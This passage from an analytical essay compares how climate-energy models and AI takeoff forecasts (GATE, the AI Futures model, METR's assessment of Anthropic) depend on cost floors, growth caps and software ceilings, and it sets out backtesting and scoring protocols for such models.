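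The agreement between nine teams was weaker evidence than it looked, because modellers often calibrated their scenarios to those of the International Energy Agency (IEA). *Why solar keeps being underestimated* (Creutzig, 2017) reports that the IEA predicted solar growth of 16% to 32% a year between 1998 and 2010, while actual growth averaged 38%. Even Greenpeace expected growth to slow to between 24% and 32%, which was also too low.

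### How floors and caps distort a model

Early experiments with MESSAGE and MARKAL showed that a planner who foresees learning invests only in the most promising technology. Modellers use floors and caps to prevent this and to keep their models from deploying clean technology faster than industry or society plausibly could. Way and colleagues point out that nobody knows the right limits, so modellers choose them case by case, and the choice strongly influences the results.

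A floor can matter long before the cost reaches it. Suppose the modeller applies learning only to the part of the cost above the floor F:

cost = F + (c₀ − F) × (X / X₀)^(−b)

Suppose a technology has a cost of $100, a floor of $50 and a learning rate of 20% that applies only to the cost above the floor. The first doubling of cumulative production lowers the cost to $90 instead of $80, so the floor halves the effective learning rate from the start. After three doublings the cost is about $76, compared with $51 on the ordinary curve. If the cost instead follows the ordinary curve and stops at $50, the floor has no effect until after the third doubling.

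A growth cap raises modeled costs even when the learning rate is right. According to Creutzig, solar modules became about 23% cheaper with each doubling of installed capacity. At that learning rate, if capacity grows 38% a year, it increases 25-fold in ten years and the cost falls by 70%. If a model caps growth at 19% a year, capacity increases less than sixfold and the cost falls by only 48%.

A floor can only raise costs and a cap can only reduce deployment, so averaging several models doesn't cancel the error. The limits also reinforce each other, because higher costs reduce deployment, which in turn reduces learning.

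Way and colleagues found that observed solar costs had repeatedly fallen below the floors that modellers published between 1997 and 2020. They know of no empirical evidence for cost floors and don't use them in their own forecasts, which extrapolate learning curves with error bars. Some lowest cost must exist, since a solar farm needs glass, metal, land and labour, but modellers can't work out its value from that alone.

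Way and colleagues' model works without cost floors, but an optimising model may still need them. They set deployment by hand, along S-shaped paths on which growth eventually slows to 2% a year, so they don't need a floor to prevent a surge in deployment when solar power becomes cheap.

### Other causes of the error

Creutzig also blames the way models represented policy and behaviour. Many reduced climate policy to a single carbon price, so they had no equivalent of Germany's feed-in tariff. They assumed society always minimises costs, but some households were willing to pay extra for panels on their own roofs. Many also represented learning poorly, so even with the additional deployment, their modelled costs would not have fallen enough.

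In *The underestimated potential of solar energy to mitigate climate change*, Creutzig, Agoston and colleagues (2017) updated the energy-economy model REMIND with observed solar capacity and costs and revised learning rates. Solar power then supplied 30% of the world's electricity in 2050 with pessimistic cost floors, and up to 50% with optimistic ones. An earlier comparison of scenarios for the IPCC had given 5% to 17%. The choice of floor accounts for up to 20 percentage points, and most of the remaining difference from the earlier scenarios probably comes from the newer data and learning rates.

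Some studies still use outdated cost assumptions. *Systematic Underestimation*, a review by the German solar research institute ISFH, covers 60 studies of energy systems that get at least 95% of their electricity from renewables. About 18% of them assume that solar capacity will still cost more than €500 per kilowatt in 2050, although it already costs less. This sample is weak evidence about climate-economy models in general, but one would expect studies of almost fully renewable systems to be careful about the price of solar power.

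### What can be said for the modellers

Modellers call these results projections because each holds only under the policies it assumes. That explains part of the error, since feed-in tariffs led to deployment that few scenarios included. But the 2,905 projections included scenarios with strict climate policy and rapid innovation, which also missed by a wide margin. A range of scenarios is of little use for planning if the actual outcome lies so far outside it.

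Panels are also only part of the cost of solar power, because the grid must still meet demand when the sun isn't shining. Creutzig expects storage to matter more than panels for future investment. Way and colleagues estimate that the world would spend about $670 billion on electricity networks in 2050 in a fast transition to clean energy, compared with $530 billion if fossil fuels stayed dominant. The whole energy system would still be cheaper, at $5.9 trillion against $6.3 trillion. The costs of integrating solar power into the grid are a good reason to doubt a model in which solar power takes over easily. But they need their own equation rather than a higher floor on panel costs, because they grow with solar power's share of electricity and a floor does not.

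Creutzig also found that modellers were too optimistic about the costs of solar power's competitors. Carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide and buries it, has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use, and nuclear power has become more expensive. Because models choose technologies by relative cost, these errors made solar power look even less competitive. They also show the danger of removing every limit and assuming that all technologies get cheaper with use. A cost floor would not have corrected the nuclear projections, because nuclear costs rose.

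### What the limits in AI models rest on

Some limits in AI models come from physics and some from engineering evidence. Modelers choose others for convenience, because the model needs a number and nobody has a good estimate.

| Limit | Value | Main ground | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat from computing (GATE) | 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year | Physics | The type of chip, and the share of the Earth's heat output that computing may use |
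| Hardware efficiency (GATE) | 100,000 times the 2025 level | Physics and engineering | Future electricity prices and how long chips last |
| Cost of expanding chip supply quickly (GATE) | Timescale of two years, exponent of 4 | Engineering evidence for the timescale | The exponent |
| Software efficiency (GATE) | 10,000 or 100,000 times the 2025 level | Convenience | Almost everything |
| Automated share of coding (AI Futures Model) | Curve levels off at 105% | Convenience | How far above 100% the ceiling should be |

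**Heat.** Chips release heat, and the Earth can radiate only so much extra heat without warming. Epoch AI estimated the resulting limit on computing by multiplying 1% of the heat the Earth radiates each year by the best efficiency it thinks current chip technology can reach. The limit is roughly a billion times the world's computing capacity when *GATE* appeared. Capacity growing 2.6-fold a year would reach it in a little over two decades.

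GATE sets this limit as a number of operations, but the heat released also depends on how efficient the chips are. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that today's chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule. At that efficiency, computing at GATE's limit would release about four times as much heat as Earth radiates now. A scenario in which chip production grows much faster than chip efficiency therefore needs a limit on heat.

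Physical limits also depend on the technology. Forethought estimates that current chip designs could become about 200 times as efficient, and that a different design could in principle gain a factor of about three million before reaching Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might go further.

**Hardware efficiency.** GATE's ceiling starts from the same chip efficiency, assumes electricity at a tenth of today's price and spreads the cost of a chip over ten years. The documentation converts the energy limit from 4-bit to 16-bit arithmetic, lowering it about 16-fold, but then uses the 4-bit figure. This mistake has little effect in a short scenario. With GATE's starting growth rate of 27.5% a year, hardware becomes 11.5 times as efficient in ten years under the published ceiling and 10.6 times as efficient under the corrected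 one.

**Chip supply.** The earlier estimate that a 2.6-fold expansion in a year would raise prices to about 15 times normal used the default exponent of 4. Epoch AI's permitted range of 3 to 5 gives about 6 to 42 times. Researchers could use companies' purchase records to find which exponent is closest. If buyers paid less than six times the normal price while capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, the whole range is too high.

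**Automated coding.** AI Futures Project says it set the ceiling above 100% because a curve that levelled off at exactly 100% would always leave some important coding tasks that people do better. This justifies a ceiling above 100%, but not the choice of 105% over 101% or 110%. On a curve like METR's with v at 0.35, lowering the ceiling to 101% would raise the effective compute needed for full automation about 100 times. If effective compute grows thirteenfold a year, that would delay full automation by about 21 months. Raising the ceiling to 110% would bring it forward by about nine months. The effect is smaller when the group uses a separate trend, such as company revenue, to fix the point of full automation, because the ceiling then changes only the path towards it.

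### The software ceiling

*GATE* slows software progress as efficiency S approaches its maximum:

growth rate = growth rate without a ceiling × (log S_max − log S) / (log S_max − log S₀)

Because the formula uses logarithms, growth slows early. With a ceiling of 10,000 times the starting level, growth has already halved when software is 100 times as efficient as at the start, or 1% of the maximum. In Rob Hart's energy model, which also has a ceiling, growth has slowed by only 1% when a technology reaches 1% of its maximum.

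Suppose software efficiency would otherwise grow at GATE's starting rate of 70% a year (a continuous rate, which doubles it each year). After ten years, the result depends heavily on a ceiling that software never reaches:

| Ceiling, relative to the starting level | Software efficiency after ten years |
|---|---|
| 50 (lowest value GATE allows) | 26 times |
| 10⁴ (default in GATE's parameter table) | 135 times |
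| 10⁵ (default in the accompanying text) | 190 times |
| 10⁸ (highest value GATE allows) | 340 times |
| No ceiling | 1,100 times |

Epoch AI calls this parameter highly speculative and offers three rough arguments for it. One compares the compute used to train a leading image classifier with a theoretical minimum, which implies a possible 10-billion-fold gain. The calculation uses ImageNet's 1,000 image categories as the number of examples, although the dataset has about 1.3 million training images. Using 1.3 million in the same calculation gives a gain of about 25,000-fold. Another argument compares the compute a human brain uses in 30 years with the estimated compute needed to train human-level AI, which gives a trillion-fold gap.

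The remaining argument is that software has improved about 10,000-fold since 2014 and has a better than even chance of doing so again. This comes closest to the default, but it describes progress that Epoch AI thinks is likely. A ceiling should be a level that software can't exceed, so setting it at a likely outcome rules out anything better than expected.

Other estimates are much higher. Forethought estimates about 10¹² in what it calls a rough research note. It assumes that a future model would be 10⁵ times less efficient than a human learner, then multiplies that by 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ because the brain is far from optimal. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives 10⁶ to 10¹⁶, measured from the point when AI has automated AI research. GATE users can't enter Forethought's figure, because the permitted range stops at 10⁸.

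Most simulations of METR's model, which has no software ceiling, produce a gain of between 1,000-fold and 10-million-fold by 2035. Much of that range lies above GATE's default ceiling. The two models would therefore give different results for the 2030s even if they used the same research exponents.

### How to check a limit

The REMIND study showed how much its floor mattered by reporting results for more than one. The same check works for any limit:

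1. Write down the source of the number and whether it rests on physics, engineering evidence or convenience. Put the latest observed value beside it and work out when the current trend would cross the limit. At 15% a year, a cost halves in a little over four years, so a floor at half of today's cost will soon matter.
2. Run the model without the limit. If it then buys only one technology or goes to infinity, the limit is standing in for something the model lacks, such as uncertainty about costs or the time it takes to build factories. Modelling that directly is usually better.
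3. Remove the limits one at a time and then all together. A cost floor may seem unimportant only because a growth cap stops deployment before the cost gets that low.
4. Change how the limit takes effect as well as its level. GATE's software ceiling would have little effect on the first ten years if it slowed growth only near the maximum.
5. Publish the main result with and without the limit, along with the share of simulations in which it made a difference.

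Anyone can do much of this for GATE, because Epoch AI provides a public version with adjustable settings. AI Futures Project has already replaced one simplification with a mechanism. Its model used to apply software improvements immediately, but now simulates the training run a developer needs to benefit from them. This change makes very fast takeoffs less likely and lets the group study policies that restrict compute, which a fixed minimum takeoff length would not allow.

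When a mechanism is too hard to model, modelers can use a limit instead and treat its value as uncertain. One of the group's forecasters gives each simulation a maximum takeoff length of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, with equal probability. The maximum stands in for AI's effect on chip research, which the model omits. A quarter of simulations also get a minimum of six months to allow for unknown delays. These numbers are guesses, but readers can see the reasons for them, and no single guess determines the result.

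### Leaving out a limit

Omitting a ceiling from a model implies that any ceiling lies beyond the range the model simulates. This is fairly harmless for solar power, because cumulative production takes longer to double as solar panels saturate the market, so costs fall more slowly even without a floor.

AI research has no such brake if each improvement speeds up the next. In the earlier example of fully automated research, with λ at 0.6, β at 0.4 and software efficiency initially rising fivefold a year, the equation gives infinite efficiency after 3.1 years. The table shows the effect of adding a ceiling, either as a hard stop or through GATE's gradual slowdown.

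| Ceiling, relative to the starting level | Years until software reaches a hard stop | Fastest growth rate with a hard stop (start = 1) | Fastest growth rate with GATE's slowdown (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 2.6 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| 10⁵ | 2.8 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 10⁸ | 3.0 | 40 | 4.0 |
| 10¹² | 3.1 | 250 | 17 |

With a hard stop, the level of the ceiling barely changes when the runaway ends, but it determines how far the runaway goes. With GATE's slowdown, a ceiling of 10⁴ nearly eliminates the runaway, because progress now speeds up at the start only if

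λ − β > 1 / ln(S_max / S₀)

The right-hand side is 0.11 for a ceiling of 10⁴ and 0.04 for 10¹². With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, software progress would speed up under the 10¹² ceiling and slow down from the start under the 10⁴ ceiling. If a modeller estimates λ and β carefully but picks a ceiling for convenience, the ceiling may therefore determine whether a runaway can happen.

Removing the ceiling is itself an assumption about growth. At 250 times its starting rate, software efficiency would double more than once a day. Training time would slow progress before software reached a ceiling of 10¹², and Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists a July 2026 report on another constraint, the difficulty of dividing research among many AI workers. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) has progress level off at the "limits of intelligence", but warns that only some of its parameters come from data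 and the rest are intuitive guesses. If a modeller leaves out the ceiling because nobody can estimate it, the model still needs to include at least training time or the difficulty of dividing research, or its fastest simulations will describe progress that no developer could carry out.

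## Testing the model on past data

Before relying on a cost floor or a research exponent, a modeller can backtest it by fitting the model to data up to a past date, running it forward and comparing the forecast with what followed. The teams whose solar projections failed could have done this with the cost data they already had. Checking how well a model fits all the data is a much weaker test, because a model with enough adjustable parameters can match almost anything. Running the model thousands of times with different parameter values doesn't replace a backtest, because every run uses the same equations.

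### A growth model over the twentieth century

Millner and McDermott (2016), in *Model confirmation in climate economics*, asked how well DICE's model of economic growth would have forecast American growth during the twentieth century. They chose DICE partly because it has a growth equation that can be fitted to old data, whereas two other well-known models, PAGE and FUND, take economic growth from outside scenarios.

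Productivity in DICE is how much the economy produces from given amounts of capital and labour. Its growth rate starts at one value and gradually falls to a lower one. Millner and McDermott estimated this path from American data for 1870 to 1920, then forecast output from 1920 onwards. They made the test easier by giving the model the actual size of the workforce after 1920.

The estimated path fitted the first fifty years well but fell far short of actual productivity in the second half of the century. Growth sped up after the Second World War, and the data available in 1920 showed no sign that it would. The error also compounded, because when forecast productivity is too low, so are output and investment, and the forecast capital stock falls further behind the actual one every year.

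A poor result from one starting date could be bad luck, so Millner and McDermott repeated the test for every year from 1900 to 1980, using 30 years of data to forecast the next 30. In most cases, actual growth fell outside the forecast range. With 50-year windows, the model did well on forecasts made after the war and badly on earlier ones. Testing it on only the latest sixty years would therefore have made it seem more reliable than it was.

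Part of this failure comes from the ranges, which were bound to be too narrow because they reflect uncertainty about the model's parameters but leave out later shocks to the economy. That does not explain why the forecast from 1920 missed in the same direction for decades.

Productivity matters so much because it determines how rich future people are, and therefore how heavily the model discounts harm to them. DICE's discount rate is approximately

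δ + η × g

where δ is the rate at which society discounts the future for its own sake, η measures how much less an extra dollar is worth to richer people, and g is consumption growth. With δ at 1% and η at 2, $100 of climate damage a century from now is worth about $5 today if consumption grows by 1% a year. If it grows by 2% a year, the same damage is worth about 70 cents. One percentage point of growth therefore changes the value of preventing the damage more than sevenfold.

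Millner and McDermott also tried two models with endogenous productivity, which did worse. Their equations either could not be estimated from historical data or, once estimated, gave wildly unstable forecasts. Making productivity endogenous may be necessary to answer a policy question, but it doesn't make a forecast more accurate.

### Learning curves with error bars

Way and colleagues used a version of the learning curve that gives a range as well as a central forecast. Each year, the logarithm of cost falls in proportion to the growth of cumulative production, plus or minus a random shock:

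change in log cost = −b × (change in log X) + shock

The modeller estimates b and the typical size of the shocks, σ, from m years of data. A forecast τ years ahead then has two sources of error. New shocks arrive every year and accumulate, which adds σ²τ to the variance. The estimate of b is also slightly wrong because it rests on only m years, and that mistake pushes the forecast the same way every year, which adds σ²τ²/m. In the simplest case, where production grows steadily,

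variance of log cost after τ years = σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

A forecaster can calculate this before seeing any outcomes. With yearly shocks of about 10%, the 95% ranges are roughly as follows.

| Years of past data | Years ahead | Range, as a multiple of the central forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.47 to 2.1 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.34 to 2.9 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.29 to 3.5 |

When a forecast extends as far into the future as the data extend into the past, half of the variance of the forecast error comes from error in estimating the trend. Most data series on AI are only a few years old, so this applies to almost any AI forecast for the 2030s.

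To test the method, researchers made about 6,000 cost forecasts for 50 technologies, starting from past dates and using only the data available at each date. The forecasts looked up to 20 years ahead, and at every horizon the errors closely matched the sizes the method had predicted. A method can pass this test and still often be wrong by a factor of two, as long as it predicted errors that large. The evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests, because there are about 120 per technology and most of them overlap.

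Way and colleagues applied the method separately to solar, wind, batteries and the electrolysers that make hydrogen. Most later costs of solar, wind and batteries fell within the 95% ranges. Electrolysers had a short and volatile record, so their forecasts were less accurate and their ranges wider. These tests used the actual deployment in later years, so they checked the cost forecasts given deployment, but not whether anyone could have forecast deployment.

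A forecast published before the outcome is stronger evidence than a test on past data, because nobody can adjust it to fit the result. In 2010, researchers used a simple learning curve to forecast solar costs in 2020. Their forecast was far more accurate than any projection made at the time with climate-economy models or by the International Energy Agency.

Yet the backtests could not show that deployment lowers cost, because forecasts that assumed a fixed percentage fall every year, regardless of production, were about as accurate. Nordhaus showed algebraically that the two equations can't be told apart while production grows at a steady rate, as it can for decades in successful technologies. Way and colleagues chose the learning curve because it makes sense that more effort brings more progress, but they reached similar overall conclusions when they repeated their analysis with fixed yearly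 trends.

They did not use equations with several causes, such as the two-factor learning curve, because nobody had tested them properly. When there is little data, extra parameters tend to improve the fit to past data but make forecasts worse. This is also a risk for AI scenario models such as the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters.

### Testing a response to policy

Suppose the cost of a product has fallen by 10% a year while cumulative production grew by 30% a year. A fixed trend of 10% a year fits this history, and so does a learning curve with b = 0.40. If cumulative production keeps growing at 30%, both also forecast the next ten years correctly. But suppose a policy cuts that growth to 10% a year. The fixed trend still puts the cost at 35% of today's level after ten years, while the learning curve puts it at 68%. A backtest on the years of steady growth would give the two models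 the same score, though at least one of them is badly wrong about the policy's effect on cost.

Modellers can also use the outside shocks that help to separate parameters, such as wartime weapons orders or a sudden loss of chips, to test the model's predicted response. They fit the model to the years before the shock, enter the changed input and compare the predicted change in progress with the actual one.

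A model can also forecast poorly and still be useful for policy. DICE's growth model missed the post-war boom, but we can learn little from that error about how much a carbon tax reduces emissions. Modellers should therefore report how well a model forecasts separately from how well it estimates the effects of policy.

### What AI models can be tested on now

Thomas Kwa would have liked to backtest his small model of AI research, but METR's note on the model concludes that this is probably not feasible. The model is mainly about the effect of automation, and there was very little automation before 2025. In Kwa's equation, with the labour exponent of 0.225 used earlier, automating 5% of research tasks speeds up software research by about 1%. Estimates of yearly progress in training efficiency range from 1.8-fold to 6.4-fold, so a 1% effect would be undetectable.

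Modellers can still test parts of the model. The equation for software progress contains staff and compute as well as automation, so a modeller could fit it to data up to 2023, enter the actual staff and compute since then, and compare its prediction with measured efficiency in 2025. The equation should predict 2025 efficiency more accurately than a straight-line extrapolation of past efficiency does.

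The curve that turns effective compute into automated tasks can also be tested. Anthropic's figures, which count only work that AI does with broad human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, a roughly 35-fold increase in the odds. If effective compute grew thirteenfold a year, it rose about threefold in those five months, so Kwa's speed of automation, v, would have to be about 3.3 to match. Even if effective compute had grown twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, v would have to be about 1.7. Both values are well above METR's highest, 0.67.

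This is only a partial refutation, because work can move quickly from close to broad supervision without changing which tasks AI helps with. But a modeller who calibrates to Anthropic's figures can't also use METR's range for v.

It is harder to check how much research speeds up when researchers become more productive. In a July note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) guessed that overall research and development would run twice as fast once AI made researchers about 3.5 times as productive. In Kwa's equation, that implies a labour exponent of about 0.55, well above the maximum of 0.35 in his ranges. With an exponent of 0.35, the same productivity gain would make progress only about 1.5 times as fast. Two estimates from the same organisation, five months apart, therefore imply very different returns to labour.

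Kwa suggests several ways to measure the inputs, including randomised trials, transcripts of real work with AI agents, and surveys of lab employees. Each has known flaws. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and found that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. According to METR's (2026) update on its own trial, developers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so the measured effect is probably a lower bound.

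### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from one company, Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

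METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
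| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

METR suggests that the figure across all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The choice of models also affects whether the pace of progress appears to have changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump. Including unreleased models makes that argument much harder to sustain.

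METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Applying that share to the logarithm of a twofold speedup gives 2^0.8, or about 1.7, which is the figure the AI Futures Project used. The same calculation gives about 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range and 2.4 at the top.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Epoch AI found earlier that models trained to reason at length improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of its four metrics, with no acceleration on the fourth. The shift to these models came with more reinforcement learning and more compute for running models, so capabilities can accelerate without AI doing the research. METR's assessment is still the better evidence for a modeller because METR could look at staff, compute and AI use as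 well as scores, but its attribution of the acceleration to AI remains a guess.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, analysis of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models, which a modeller would need to test a research equation. Outsiders can check the benchmark trend, but they have to trust METR on what caused it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders cannot verify this finding.

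The assessment also showed that a forecast is hard to compare to a threshold when the two are close. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on a doubling of the pace of progress. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

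On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The declaration can't count as an observation when someone scores a scenario model, because that would mean checking one forecast against another. It can still be reasonable for a company to act on expectations, since waiting for proof could mean acting too late.

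### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

AI could speed up research for some time before the wider economy changes. Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) tests for the wider change. It defines a singularity as economic growth that accelerates without limit as computers and software replace other inputs. This requires information capital to substitute easily for labour, with an elasticity of substitution above 1. Cheap computing would then take over a growing share of production, so productivity growth should accelerate and capital's share of income should rise towards 100%.

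Nordhaus looked for these signs in American data and concluded that a singularity was not near. Productivity growth was not accelerating. Capital's share had risen, but so slowly that a singularity would be many decades away.

The formula for income shares shows why these indicators react slowly. With a substitution parameter ρ of 0.2, the ratio of capital's share to labour's share grows at only 0.2 times the growth rate of capital per worker. If capital per worker grows by 3% a year, capital's share takes more than 400 years to rise from 40% to 90%. At 20% a year, the same rise takes about 65 years.

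Recent figures do not change Nordhaus's answer. World output still grows by about 3% a year. The leading AI companies' revenue was only about 0.02% of world output in late 2025. Even after another year of fourfold growth, it would be below 0.1%, so it can't have moved capital's share by a tenth of a percentage point. This is compatible with METR's finding, because faster progress on well-specified tasks may take years to affect output. Most AI scenario models forecast such a delay. If a modeller states how long it will last, Nordhaus's indicators can be used to test the forecast when that time is up.

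### How the AI Futures forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project has the most useful public record of AI forecasts because it keeps revising its model and explaining why. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then research during 2027. The scenario rested on a model that, at its median settings, predicted a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028. Eli Lifland's own median was 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes.

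In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* made the forecast date of full coding automation three to five years later, more because of better modelling of how AI speeds up research than because of new evidence. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved the date earlier, mostly because of data. METR had revised its time-horizon test, new models had continued the fast trend, and the forecasters cut their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added evidence from coding speedups and company revenue, because forecasters disagreed about which time horizon would mean full automation, but the forecast dates barely changed.

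| Revision | Milestone | Forecast | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2027 to 2028 (model) | First model |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | 2032 (model) | Changed equations |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Daniel Kokotajlo: mid-2028, from late 2029 | New data, and a lower requirement for automation |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier | New kinds of evidence |
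| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 (all forecasters) | METR's estimate for Anthropic |

The November revision was the most dramatic. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher, able to replace all of a company's human researchers, would arrive before 2029. This is a harder milestone than automating the company's coding. After METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, and all of them now expect the milestone in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

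A large revision made sense because METR had measured something very close to what the model predicts. But the measurement covers only one company, has a wide range and relies on redacted evidence. If AI had sped up Anthropic's progress by a factor of only 1.2, the bottom of the range, there would be little reason to move the date by years.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Most qualitative predictions were on schedule. In the original grading, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave a mean of 75%, though they considered that method worse. Progress was therefore behind the scenario's schedule on most quantitative measures but, by late 2026, ahead of it on the speed of research.

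### A testing protocol

Models like these need a record that shows which part of the model was wrong. The table shows what such a record could contain, using the earlier worked example of Kwa's equations, which starts from 35% automation.

| Quantity | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated share of research tasks | 35% | 56% | 76% |
| Speedup of software research from AI | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
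| Yearly growth in software efficiency | 5-fold | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |

If someone had frozen these predictions in January 2026, they could already score one of them. The example predicts a speedup of about 1.2 by November, while METR's assessment implies 1.7. The prediction is at the very bottom of METR's range. METR's figure covers all progress, including progress from growing compute, so the gap for software research alone is probably larger.

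A workable protocol has six steps:

1. **Freeze a version.** Archive the code, parameters, input data and date, so that anyone can run exactly the same model later. Improvements go into a new version.
2. **List quantities and dates.** Include early steps, such as compute, staff and software efficiency, as well as the final milestone, which may be years away. State exactly how to measure each quantity. METR's evaluators Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure, so name a substitute for any benchmark that models may soon max out.
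3. **Give a range and a rival forecast.** About 90% of outcomes should fall within the 90% ranges. A straight-line extrapolation is a good rival, because a complex model that can't beat it has not earned its extra parameters.
4. **Score everything on the planned dates.** Fix the weights in advance. For yes-or-no events, a simple score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. A forecaster who gave 4% to something that then happened scores 0.92, while one who gave 50% scores 0.25, and lower is better. Then rerun the frozen model with the actual compute and staff. If the error disappears, the equations were fine and the forecast of inputs was wrong. Do the same after any sudden change in inputs, to test the response to policy.
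5. **Let an outsider check confidential data.** A developer can give its internal measurements to an evaluator such as METR, which can publish the score without the data. The developer should agree to this before anyone knows the result.
6. **Publish every revision with its cause.** Label each change as new data, a new parameter value, a new equation or a corrected mistake, and run the old and new versions on the same data. The December 2025 revision would then show how many years came from the equations and how many from the evidence.

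## Comparing models and running policy experiments

Nobody has halted compute growth worldwide, so past data cannot settle how a halt would affect AI progress. Climate modellers have the same problem with carbon taxes high enough to end emissions. Their main method has been to run many models on the same task, change one assumption about technology, and work out why the results differ.

### The Innovation Modeling Comparison Project

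Modellers overstate how much learning from deployment reduces the cost of climate policy if they compare it with a baseline in which technology does not improve. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) summarises a 2004 review by Sijm, in which learning typically cut this cost by 20% to 40% over fifty years in detailed energy models, and by 60% to 80% over a century. But some of that learning would have happened without climate policy. When van Vuuren and colleagues measured the saving against a baseline with learning but no carbon limit, it roughly halved.

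The Innovation Modeling Comparison Project, which reported in 2006, built this correction into its design. Each team first ran its model with endogenous technology and no climate policy, which gave a baseline path for technology. The team then limited carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, for example to 450 or 550 parts per million, and compared two cases. In one, technology stayed on the baseline path, and in the other it could respond to the policy. The difference in cost is the saving from induced change. Ten models took part, which Edenhofer and Lessmann (2006), in *How to incorporate endogenous technological change in climate economy models*, sorted by type:

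| Type | How the model reaches an answer | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal growth | Maximises welfare over time | ENTICE-BR, FEEM-RICE, DEMETER-1CCS, AIM/Dynamic-Global, MIND |
| Energy system | Minimises the cost of meeting energy demand | MESSAGE-MACRO, GET-LFL, DNE21+ |
| General equilibrium | Balances all markets one period at a time | IMACLIM-R |
| Simulation | Runs forward from a starting point | E3MG |

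Edenhofer, Lessmann and colleagues (2006) report in *Induced Technological Change* that induced change lowered costs in every model, and that most models put the cost of meeting the limits below 1% of the century's discounted world output. According to the IPCC, the saving at 450 parts per million ranged across models from almost nothing to about 90%.

The average saving was also somewhat exaggerated, because other assumptions affected costs too. When a meta-analysis for the British government's Stern Review separated these effects, the average saving in 2030 shrank from 2.7% of world output to 1.3% under the tighter limit, and from 1.1% to 0.4% under the looser one.

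Edenhofer and colleagues trace the disagreement to four main causes. Models with low baseline emissions had less to cut. In some models, climate policy also corrected other economic distortions, so it brought a net benefit. Investors looked further ahead in some models than in others. The models also differed in whether and how they included carbon-free backstops and carbon capture. The IPCC adds that the available options and the degree of crowding out mattered more than learning from deployment.

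The teams therefore used the same target but different baselines, so anyone who saw only the cost figures could have attributed to innovation differences that came partly from emissions forecasts. Calibration can mislead in a similar way. Goulder and Mathai found that research cut marginal abatement costs by 29% by 2050 and learning cut them by 39%, but they had calibrated their model to a 30% saving.

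### Fitting one small model to 739 scenarios

Coppens and colleagues describe the trade-offs between the usual methods. Running many models on the same inputs shows how much structure matters, but it takes so much work that teams can try few settings. Varying one model gives a well-controlled experiment, but it covers only that model's structure. Regressing published results on model features covers many models, but it usually shows only the direction of an effect.

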